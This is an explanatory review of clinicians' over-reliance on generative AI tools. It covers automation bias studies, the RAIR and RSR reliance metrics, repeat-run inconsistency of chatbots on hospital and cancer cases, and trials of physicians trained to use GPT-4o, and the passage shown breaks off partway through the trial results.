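# Clinician over-reliance on generative AI, inconsistent decisions, and training to counter them

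## Over-reliance, variability and how each is measured

Generative AI in clinical work mostly means large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate answers, drafts or summaries word by word. Clinicians use them to suggest diagnoses, answer clinical questions, draft messages to patients and write notes. Clinicians may accept output that is wrong or ignore output that is right. They may also reach different decisions about similar patients because the tool answers the same question differently at different times. Training courses and rules on human review are meant to counter both problems, and judging whether they succeed requires some agreement on what to measure.

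An LLM computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This procedure does not by itself check the answer against the patient or the medical literature, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Many medical products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches passages from guidelines, textbooks or journals, and the model writes its answer from these and cites them. However, an answer may not reflect the sources it cites, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

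### The tools and how many clinicians use them

The simplest tool is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini, into which the clinician types a history or a question. Medical question-answering tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI work similarly but draw on medical literature and often give references. Other tools are built into the electronic health record, such as checkers that read what the clinician has entered and give warnings or recommendations unasked. Drafting tools write replies to patients' messages for the clinician to edit and send. AI scribes listen to the consultation and draft the clinical note. These categories are starting to overlap. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) observes that scribes increasingly also recommend tests and treatment steps.

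The type of tool affects how much thinking the clinician does before seeing the AI's output. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has to decide what matters in the case. A recommendation that appears in the record without being requested requires no such work, and Hunton and colleagues expect that it could cut short the clinician's own reasoning, though they have no data on this. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve AI output before it takes effect. Hunton and colleagues are doubtful about this safeguard because decades of research have found that people are unreliable at supervising automated systems over long periods.

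OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a summary of an October 2026 JAMA paper. The researchers examined about 270 million queries from some 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Clinical decisions made up 51.9% of physicians' queries, with more about treatment and management (33.1%) than diagnosis (13.9%). TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, and that clinicians with under ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. This matters for over-reliance because clinicians have less knowledge with which to catch a wrong answer when they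 ask outside their field or early in their careers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data. The data do not show what clinicians did with the answers.

Surveys cover more tools but are less precise. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reported that 81% of nearly 1,700 US physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. The figure covers AI of any kind, not only LLMs. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Other uses included documenting codes, charts or visits (28%), drafting replies to patients (19%) and helping with diagnosis (17%). TechTarget reported the same survey's result as 72% of 2,051 physicians, and it is unclear why the two accounts differ.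 Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, found 63% among its own members in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. It seems safe to say that roughly 60% to 80% of US physicians use AI in their work.

The best figure for generative AI alone comes from a January 2026 survey of 1,004 UK general practitioners (GPs), reported in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). In it, 52% said they used generative AI in clinical practice. The figure was 20% in a national survey in early 2024. Of the 522 users, 51% wrote letters with it and 41% had it document consultations as they happened. Some used it for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (28%), or for treatment options (27%). ChatGPT was the most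 common tool (67%), ahead of Heidi Health's scribe (46%). The respondents were a convenience sample from one website for doctors, so the true national share could be higher or lower.

### Terms for going wrong with a machine

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output when the clinician could reasonably have spotted the error. If no reasonable GP could have spotted it, the fault lies with the tool, and training the GP would not have helped. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have improved the decision. It is easy to overlook because the result looks like an ordinary medical mistake.

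Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the definition by the psychologist Mosier and her colleagues, in which automated cues replace a vigilant search for information. Their definition includes errors of commission, which are acts based on wrong advice, and errors of omission, which are failures to do something needed, for instance because the tool did not mention it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, predicts that LLMs will lead to both. Its example of commission is starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

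Automation bias can occur even when the correct information is in plain view. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who noticed that the drug shown on an automated dispensing cabinet's screen differed from the one in the patient's medication record, and assumed the screen was correct. The patient needed 300 mg of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

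Anchoring is a more general habit of leaning towards the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A clinician who anchors on a wrong AI suggestion will over-rely on it, but clinicians can also anchor on their own diagnosis and dismiss a better one from the tool, so it may matter which comes first. Automation complacency concerns how well people monitor a system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. As tools improve, clinicians may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain.

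The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) traces this long-standing idea in automation research to a 2004 review by Lee and See, which tied appropriate trust to avoiding serious automation failures. Calibration is particularly hard with LLMs because their errors do not fall where a person would expect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of such systems "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A physician who has watched a chatbot identify a rare syndrome therefore cannot assume that it will get a routine dose right.

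Over the long run, clinicians may also lose abilities by relying on a tool, which is called deskilling. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians had at least some concern about this.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation, where researchers studied how pilots use automated aids. Some of their findings are relevant to human review in hospitals. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews deciding together were as subject to automation bias as people deciding alone. This suggests that a second reviewer looking at the same display adds little protection. In the same study, participants did better when researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another study, making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions reduced the bias.

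In the systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) examined how often automation bias occurs, what makes it more or less severe and what might reduce it. They searched several research fields, focusing on software that supports clinical decisions. Most studies found that such software improved performance overall, but the reviewers warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce, which applies equally to LLMs.

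In a later review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias occurs in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer takes a lot of mental effort. The prevailing view had linked the bias to multitasking, as when a pilot watches many instruments at once. They also noted that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in a study of heart tracings accepted incorrect computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

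In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The suggestion was right for the first ten images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience, though least among the most experienced. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

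The size of these drops should be interpreted with caution because the radiologists did not also read the images without the aid, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reported. It is therefore unknown how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged anyway. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have created more trust than a tool with a 30% error rate would in practice. The experiment predates current tools, and it concerned a single category on an image, which is very different from a page of argued text. It is good evidence that automation bias affects experts, but it does not reliably show how much the bias would affect someone using an LLM today.

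Another mammography study examined errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that radiologists also fixated less often and for a shorter time in those cases, which suggests that the false reassurance affected their search as well as their final judgement.

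### Why fluent text may hide errors

Hunton and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble from LLMs than from older decision aids, which typically produced a single fixed output such as a risk score. LLMs tend to write confidently even when their internal certainty is low, and the user cannot see that certainty. The consultation is also private. A colleague who hears a doubtful plan may look skeptical or ask a follow-up question, whereas an LLM rarely challenges the clinician's reasoning. Clinicians who feel uneasy about a case normally "perk up" and monitor it more closely. A confident answer could remove that unease without reducing the uncertainty about the patient.

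Long answers plausibly make automation bias worse, if Lyell and Coiera are right that it is more common when checking takes more effort. A BI-RADS category is one claim, which a radiologist can compare with the image. Several paragraphs on a patient with fever and joint pain may contain a dozen claims, most of them true, and the clinician would have to check each one to find any that are false.

The claim that fluent text strengthens automation bias still rests mostly on argument. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and physicians' diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible but not directly tested in the literature he identified. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong advice in confident and in hesitant wording and compare how often they followed it. Showing that clinicians follow wrong advice from an LLM would not establish that fluency is the cause,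 because the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong advice that contained no prose.

### Measuring reliance with RAIR and RSR

The simplest measures count how often people agree with the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two of these, among other measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the system's answer. Neither depends on whether the system was right, so a high value could reflect good judgement or blind deference.

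Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that separates the two. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks only at cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks only at cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. In the notation that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from their work, over cases *i*:

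$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

When the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, CA equals 1, and CAIR also equals 1 if the final answer is right. When the first answer is right and the advice is incorrect, IA equals 1, and CSR also equals 1 if the final answer is right. Every term is otherwise 0, so cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong don't count toward either ratio. Ideally, both ratios would be 100%. A clinician who accepts all the AI's advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who ignores it all scores the reverse.

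An invented example shows why a study needs both. Two doctors each work through the same 20 vignettes, short written patient cases used to test clinical reasoning. Without AI, they get the same 12 right and the other 8 wrong. The AI is right on 6 of the 8 they missed and wrong on 4 of the 12 they got right.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
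| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Right after seeing the AI's answer | 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 (70%) | 12 + 3 − 1 = 14 (70%) |

Both doctors improve by ten percentage points, so average accuracy alone would not distinguish them. But doctor A has abandoned three correct diagnoses and doctor B only one. Doctor A over-relies on the tool and would benefit from practice in challenging it, while doctor B misses half of the useful corrections. The AI alone also scores 14 of 20, so doctor A does no better than someone who copied every answer. A doctor who always knew when to follow the AI would have reached 18. Real data can show a similar mix of gains and losses. The tool of Chanda and colleagues helped 46 physicians correct 110 answers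 but led them to change 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

An accurate tool is seldom wrong on cases the clinician has solved, so RSR often rests on a handful of decisions (four, in the example), and a single changed answer can move it a long way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds little research on how valid they are across domains. Sivaraman and colleagues object that reliance is often not a choice between accepting and rejecting a recommendation. A clinician may take one part of it, or respond to a wrong diagnosis by ordering a test that turns out to be useful, and an agreement score captures neither. They would keep reliance measures but use them in more realistic experiments.

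RAIR and RSR require the clinician's own answer, recorded before seeing the AI's, and a known correct answer. Doctors who edit an AI-drafted message or sign an AI scribe's note usually haven't recorded an answer of their own first. To measure over-reliance on these tools, researchers have to plant or find errors in the drafts and count how many the clinician misses.

### Variability between runs, models and clinicians

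The same model can give different answers to the same question. It usually picks each word with some randomness, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different recommendation. Internal consistency is the share of repeated runs of one question in which a model gives its most common recommendation. If a chatbot answers a question ten times and recommends hospital admission in seven and discharge in three, its internal consistency is 70%. A clinician who asks only once sees one of those answers and can't tell that another run might have given the other recommendation. Researchers who put four hospital questions to six chatbots found this kind of inconsistency. High consistency does not imply accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

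Models also differ from each other. Hunton and colleagues note that performance varies with a model's design, its training data and the system that retrieves its sources, and that neither general chatbots nor specialised clinical tools are clearly better as a group. Two wards using different products may therefore get conflicting advice about similar patients, even if each product is consistent. Asking a second model the same question might reveal the conflict, but repeating the question to one model will not.

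The remaining variation comes from clinicians. Some paste in a whole patient note, while others type a few keywords or a short vignette. According to Hunton and colleagues, these differences in input affect the accuracy of the output, and most clinicians have had little guidance on how to judge their own prompts. Clinicians also use the tools for different tasks. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 47% of the locums (doctors who fill in temporarily) who used generative AI used it for differential diagnosis, against 21% of practice partners. The gap between novice and expert radiologists in the mammography experiment suggests that clinicians also differ in what advice they accept. When clinicians disagree after AI advice, researchers need separate records of the prompts, outputs and final decisions to identify where the disagreement came from.

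The more clinicians over-rely on the tool, the more its variability affects patients. A more consistent model would make care more uniform, but if it is consistently wrong on some question and clinicians accept its answers, every hospital that uses it will make the same mistake.

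## Six chatbots asked the same four hospital questions

Many decisions on a hospital ward have no single correct answer, because the guidelines do not quite fit the patient and experienced doctors differ. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote vignettes about four such decisions, each as terse as a busy doctor might type and ending in a yes-or-no question. They put each question five times to each of six LLMs: GPT-4o and GPT-o1 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic), Grok 3 (xAI), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) and OpenEvidence. Each run used a fresh session and the same instruction to answer as an expert hospitalist, a doctor who specialises in inpatients. They collected the 120 answers from the models' public websites, at default settings, between 24 March and 8 April 2025.

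One vignette described a 58-year-old man with heart failure, coronary disease and kidney disease whose haemoglobin had fallen to 6.9 g/dL, just under a common transfusion threshold of 7. Blood might help him, but the extra fluid could overload his heart. In another, a 72-year-old woman took apixaban, an anticoagulant, for an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors had just cauterised a bleeding ulcer, and the question was whether to restart the drug before she went home. A 67-year-old man had recovered well from pneumonia and was eager to leave, but his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen from 1.6 to 1.85 in a day. The last question was whether a 67-year-old woman with a high risk of clots, who had to stop apixaban for an angiogram, should get another anticoagulant to cover the gap, which doctors call bridging.

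The table shows each model's most common answer and how many of the five runs produced it.

| | Transfuse today? | Restart apixaban? | Discharge today? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (5) | No (5) |
| GPT-o1 | Yes (5) | No (3) | No (5) | No (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No (3) | No (5) | No (4) | No (5) |
| Grok 3 | Yes (3) | No (3) | Yes (4) | Yes (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (5) | No (3) |
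| OpenEvidence | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | Yes (5) | No (5) |
| Models for and against | 67% / 33% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 17% / 83% |

No two models gave the same four answers. Of the 24 combinations of model and question, 12 produced the same recommendation every time, six split four to one and six split three to two, an internal consistency of 0.60. Only OpenEvidence was consistent on all four questions. Its answers were short and authoritative, which Landon and colleagues thought could hide the uncertainty from a busy reader. None of the models' answers identified the questions as judgement calls.

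Some of the disagreement resembled a debate between doctors. Models that favoured transfusion relied on the threshold of 7, while those against it stressed the risk of fluid overload. Other disagreement came from plain error. Gemini advised against discharge in all five runs, misapplying the definition of acute kidney injury each time.

### How often two clinicians would get opposite advice

Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility, and *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to LLMs. Repeatability is agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester specified in advance, such as other users or prompts. Internal consistency is a simple measure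 of repeatability.

Suppose a model recommends restarting apixaban with probability *p* each time, and two clinicians each ask it once. They get opposite advice if one run favours restarting and the other does not:

$$P(\text{opposite advice}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

At a consistency of 0.6, the probability that two answers differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 for two coin tosses. At a consistency of 0.8, it is 0.32.

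If the clinicians use different models, which recommend restarting with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of opposite advice is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). GPT-4o recommended restarting in four of five runs and GPT-o1 in two of five, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Claude never recommended it and OpenEvidence always did, so on these results a clinician using Claude and one using OpenEvidence would always get opposite advice. Averaged over all four questions and all the models, the calculated chance is about 20% for two clinicians using the same model and 47% for two using different ones, so the choice of model mattered more than the randomness within each model.

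These figures assume the observed shares are accurate, but five runs are too few to establish much. A yes-or-no question asked five times cannot split more evenly than three to two, so the lowest possible score was 0.60. A model that chose between yes and no with equal probability would score 0.80 or more in three out of eight such tests. A model with a true consistency of 0.8 would give five identical answers about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). OpenEvidence's perfect consistency across four questions is less likely to be luck, but the study cannot reliably rank the other models. Four questions chosen for being contentious also cannot show how often models give inconsistent answers in everyday use.

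### Repeat tests of newer models

Landon and colleagues tested models available in spring 2025. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, ran a larger test on newer ones, using 107 real cases of pancreatic, bile-duct and related cancers that a team of specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed. Between November 2025 and May 2026, they entered each case summary four times into the consumer websites of four models and asked for one of five options, such as surgery or chemotherapy. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for the older GPT-4o. When every pair of runs is compared, two clinicians asking GPT-5.2 about the same patient would have got different treatment recommendations about a quarter of the time.

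Two other tests on patient cases also found that answers changed between repeated runs. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* reports full agreement across three runs in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline (67.8%). In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), assessments were highly consistent across ten runs for only 27 of 190 patients.

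A model can also leave out different things from one run to the next. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.5 list what a clinician should discuss with patients about the costs of a knee replacement. Experts had already decided which items were necessary for each patient. Over three runs on 24 cases, 126 of the 180 necessary items (70%) appeared every time. A clinician who relied on a single run could therefore omit a necessary item that another run would have listed.

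Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They gave 50 ethical dilemmas to 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. On 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs. The models still differed in which option they favoured.

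The design of the tests probably explains part of the gap. Chandak and colleagues wrote full vignettes that stated the patient's wishes and avoided any obvious third option, whereas the cancer cases came from real records and allowed five answers. Answers seem to vary least on exam questions, which have a right answer. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), agreement over three runs ranged from 92.3% to 100%. Newer models thus look consistent on closed, fully described questions but less consistent on real patients' cases.

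### Sources of the variation

Some of the variation arises because the software chooses words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word, and lowering it makes answers more alike but not identical. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), one small model at a low temperature worded its answer differently in up to 99% of runs, though different wording does not necessarily mean different advice. Some variation remains even at settings meant to remove all randomness. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites research that traces this partly to rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter rounding errors, which occasionally changes the word chosen. Clinicians who use the public websites usually cannot change the temperature.

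Clinicians also add variation through what they type. When Chandak and colleagues reworded the key sentences of their dilemmas, in some versions completely, the models changed their answers less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences raised the figure to 23%. This suggests that phrasing matters less than which facts the clinician includes. Hunton and colleagues warn that a clinician's choice of details can bias a short typed vignette, while a model given a full recorded history may over- or under-emphasise some details. In the transfusion case, a doctor worried about fluid overload might mention swollen legs, and one worried about the heart's oxygen supply might mention chest discomfort, so each could get an answer that matches the opinion they already held.

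Shyr and colleagues studied prompts on a much larger scale. They tested three models on 608 cases under five prompts, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 912,000 answers. Consistency varied with the prompt and did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. Answers to exam questions varied more than answers about real patients with rare diseases, the opposite of what the other studies would suggest. However, their software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, so two long answers could score as similar but end in different recommendations.

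Models also seem to differ in how they weigh values. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices in the 50 dilemmas to estimate how much weight it gave to patient autonomy, meaning respect for the patient's wishes. The estimates for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro were between 6% and 13%, compared with 44% for a panel of 25 US physicians.

Finally, companies change their products without telling users. When someone selects GPT-5.2 on the ChatGPT website, a hidden router sends the question to either a faster or a slower version. Ma and colleagues could not find out which snapshot of ChatGPT-5.5 they were testing. Two clinicians who think they are using the same tool may therefore be using different versions, and they have no way to check.

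### Whether the variation reaches patients

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians act on a chatbot's advice, so unstable advice could do harm. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, playing a patient with possible heart trouble, and answered four multiple-choice questions. On two questions they then read an answer that GPT-4 had produced in advance, and on the other two they could question GPT-4 freely. After each, they could revise their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

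The trial randomised the patient's appearance, not access to AI. No group reconsidered its answers without the chatbot, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone. GPT-4 also received a written summary that identified a subtle abnormality in the heart tracing, which the physicians had to find for themselves. Even so, the physicians did revise their decisions after seeing the chatbot's output.

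The answer the physicians saw depended on when the researchers had generated it. On the first question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct option, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. The researchers generated the GPT-4 text in April 2023 and got the same suggestions when they repeated the prompts up to August 2023. When Goh and colleagues tried the same prompts on the versions available in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed most physicians' initial mistake if they had read it.

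LLM advice also changes treatment in real clinics. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan, received LLM feedback and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Neither of these studies directly tested whether variation in LLM answers affects patients' treatment. A direct test would give clinicians answers from different runs of the same prompt and compare their decisions.

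Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes clinicians perform more alike. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, researchers randomly assigned 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands to answer vignettes with or without GPT-4o. GPT-4o improved scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, which narrowed the gap between countries. Within countries, the spread of scores shrank in Kenya but grew in Indonesia. Physicians who used the tool more gained more, so uneven use could partly explain the wider spread in Indonesia.

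Results also differ on whether LLM suggestions close the gap between less and more experienced physicians. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 physicians, seven at each level of experience, on five cases. The levels differed significantly before the physicians saw the LLM's suggestions but not afterward, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, intermediate physicians improved from 42% to 69% and senior physicians from 59% to 83%, so the gap between them narrowed only from 17 to 14 percentage points.

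The vignettes in these studies had reference answers, so clinicians could agree more just by becoming more accurate. On a judgement call with no reference answer, AI could increase agreement only if it gave all the clinicians the same advice.

### Doctors disagree on these questions too

In a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Landon and colleagues concede that six human clinicians would probably have disagreed about their vignettes as well. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note that clinicians have treated the same condition in widely different ways for over fifty years, despite long efforts to standardise treatment. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' panel were far more divided than any single model was between runs. On 24 of the 50 ethical dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Clinicians also disagree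 on questions outside ethics. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 vignettes into three levels of cardiovascular risk, and their agreement with the reference answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A single model's answers may even vary less than those of a group of doctors. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs a survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered. It asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to raise various preventive measures with a patient. Each model answered 137 times, each time as a different invented physician. The standard deviation of the physicians' ratings was typically 0.8 to 1.4 points, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.55 for the models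 (pooled medians across scenarios). Ratings varied more in both groups when the visit was short. The models also more consistently neglected advice on diet, exercise and weight. Where physicians were divided on whether to raise these subjects, 38% of them would have done so, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians.

It would be unfair, then, to hold LLMs to a standard of agreement that doctors do not meet. But one tool reversing itself is different from two doctors disagreeing. Shyr and colleagues point out that clinicians can explain their reasoning and put their differences in context. When an LLM changes its recommendation on identical input, nothing about the patient accounts for the change. However, Landon and colleagues did not ask any doctor the same question five times, so it is unknown how often doctors would reverse themselves on these vignettes.

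A model's consistency is also a poor guide to whether physicians agree. Chandak and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a model's answers to a dilemma varied and how divided physicians were about it. A clinician may get the same firm answer ten times on a decision that colleagues would disagree about. If a hospital adopts only that model, the same priorities are applied to all its patients, without the variety that second opinions normally bring.

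### Asking again, asking others and asking better

Landon and colleagues advise clinicians to ask again or try more than one model. Asking again can reveal inconsistent answers. At a consistency of 0.6, two runs will conflict 48% of the time, and three runs will include a disagreement 72% of the time. Each attempt needs a new session, because within one conversation the model's earlier answer becomes part of its input.

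The clinician then knows that the advice is unstable but not which version to follow. Taking the most common answer helps only sometimes. In the cancer cases, it raised agreement with the specialists' decision from 48.6% to 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 67.3% to 74.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-4o, agreement fell from 72.9% to 69.3%, and for GPT-5.2 it barely changed. These comparisons leave out up to ten cases per model in which no single answer was most common. Repeating the question also doesn't correct an error that a model makes consistently, like Gemini's on kidney injury.

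Asking several models is more likely to catch an error that only one of them makes, but agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models from different companies judged whether medical answers were appropriate. Of the 31 answers that all four approved, the stricter of two clinicians approved 74% and the other 84%. In 17 of the 107 cancer cases, the first answers of all four models differed from the specialists' decision. Chandak and colleagues add that choosing which models to include, and how to weight their votes, is a value judgement. Each extra model also adds time and expense, and when the models disagree, the clinician still has to decide.

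Standard prompts address a different part of the problem, the variation in what clinicians type. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found that structured prompts and tools that retrieve guidelines consistently outperformed plain questions. One chatbot was 89% accurate with access to cancer guidelines and 86% accurate without them. But Landon and colleagues got conflicting answers even though they used identical prompts throughout, so a template cannot remove the randomness or the differences between models. A template may work best alongside a fixed model version that the hospital retests after every update, which Jo and colleagues consider necessary for any clinical use. Teaching clinicians to frame their questions well has the same aim but does not require a template.

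The remaining proposal is for the tool to ask for missing information. The transfusion vignette left out whether the patient was breathless or already had too much fluid, and a consultant would probably have asked before answering. Landon and colleagues observe that LLMs given brief inputs often do not ask, and they want researchers to test tools that read the patient's chart and must ask clarifying questions before recommending anything. Models gave steadier answers to Chandak and colleagues' fully described dilemmas, which is some reason to expect more information to help. But the benefit may be limited, because the models still changed their recommendations in 13% to 30% of repeat runs on the cancer cases, whose summaries included scans, biopsies and blood tests.

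## Physicians given wrong ChatGPT advice after 20 hours of training

Chatbots will give some wrong answers however carefully a hospital sets them up, and clinicians will have to notice. One obvious way to help is to teach clinicians how LLMs work and how they fail. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run two randomised trials with physicians who had taken a course of this kind. In one trial, published in *Nature Health*, the physicians reasoned far better with GPT-4o than without it. In the other, published in *NEJM AI*, they did much worse when the researchers had put errors into GPT-4o's advice.

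### The course and the trial of access to GPT-4o

The 20-hour course covered what LLMs can do, prompt engineering (how to phrase requests to them) and critical evaluation of their output, including, according to LUMS, how to recognise the AI's errors. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, says the researchers made training a condition of entry because GPT-4o lacked medical validation and could introduce new risks by making things up. The registered minimum was only 10 hours of instruction, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. The entry criteria did not include a test, so a physician could qualify by attending without having learned much.

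The *Nature Health* trial *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 licensed physicians from several Pakistani institutions and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The other could not use an LLM but could use anything else, such as the PubMed database of medical papers or Google without its AI summaries. Everyone had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes.

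Among the 58 physicians who finished, the mean diagnostic reasoning score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), more than three times the 8-point difference the trial was planned to detect, according to its pre-registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). Physicians in both groups took about ten minutes per case, and the small difference in time could easily be chance.

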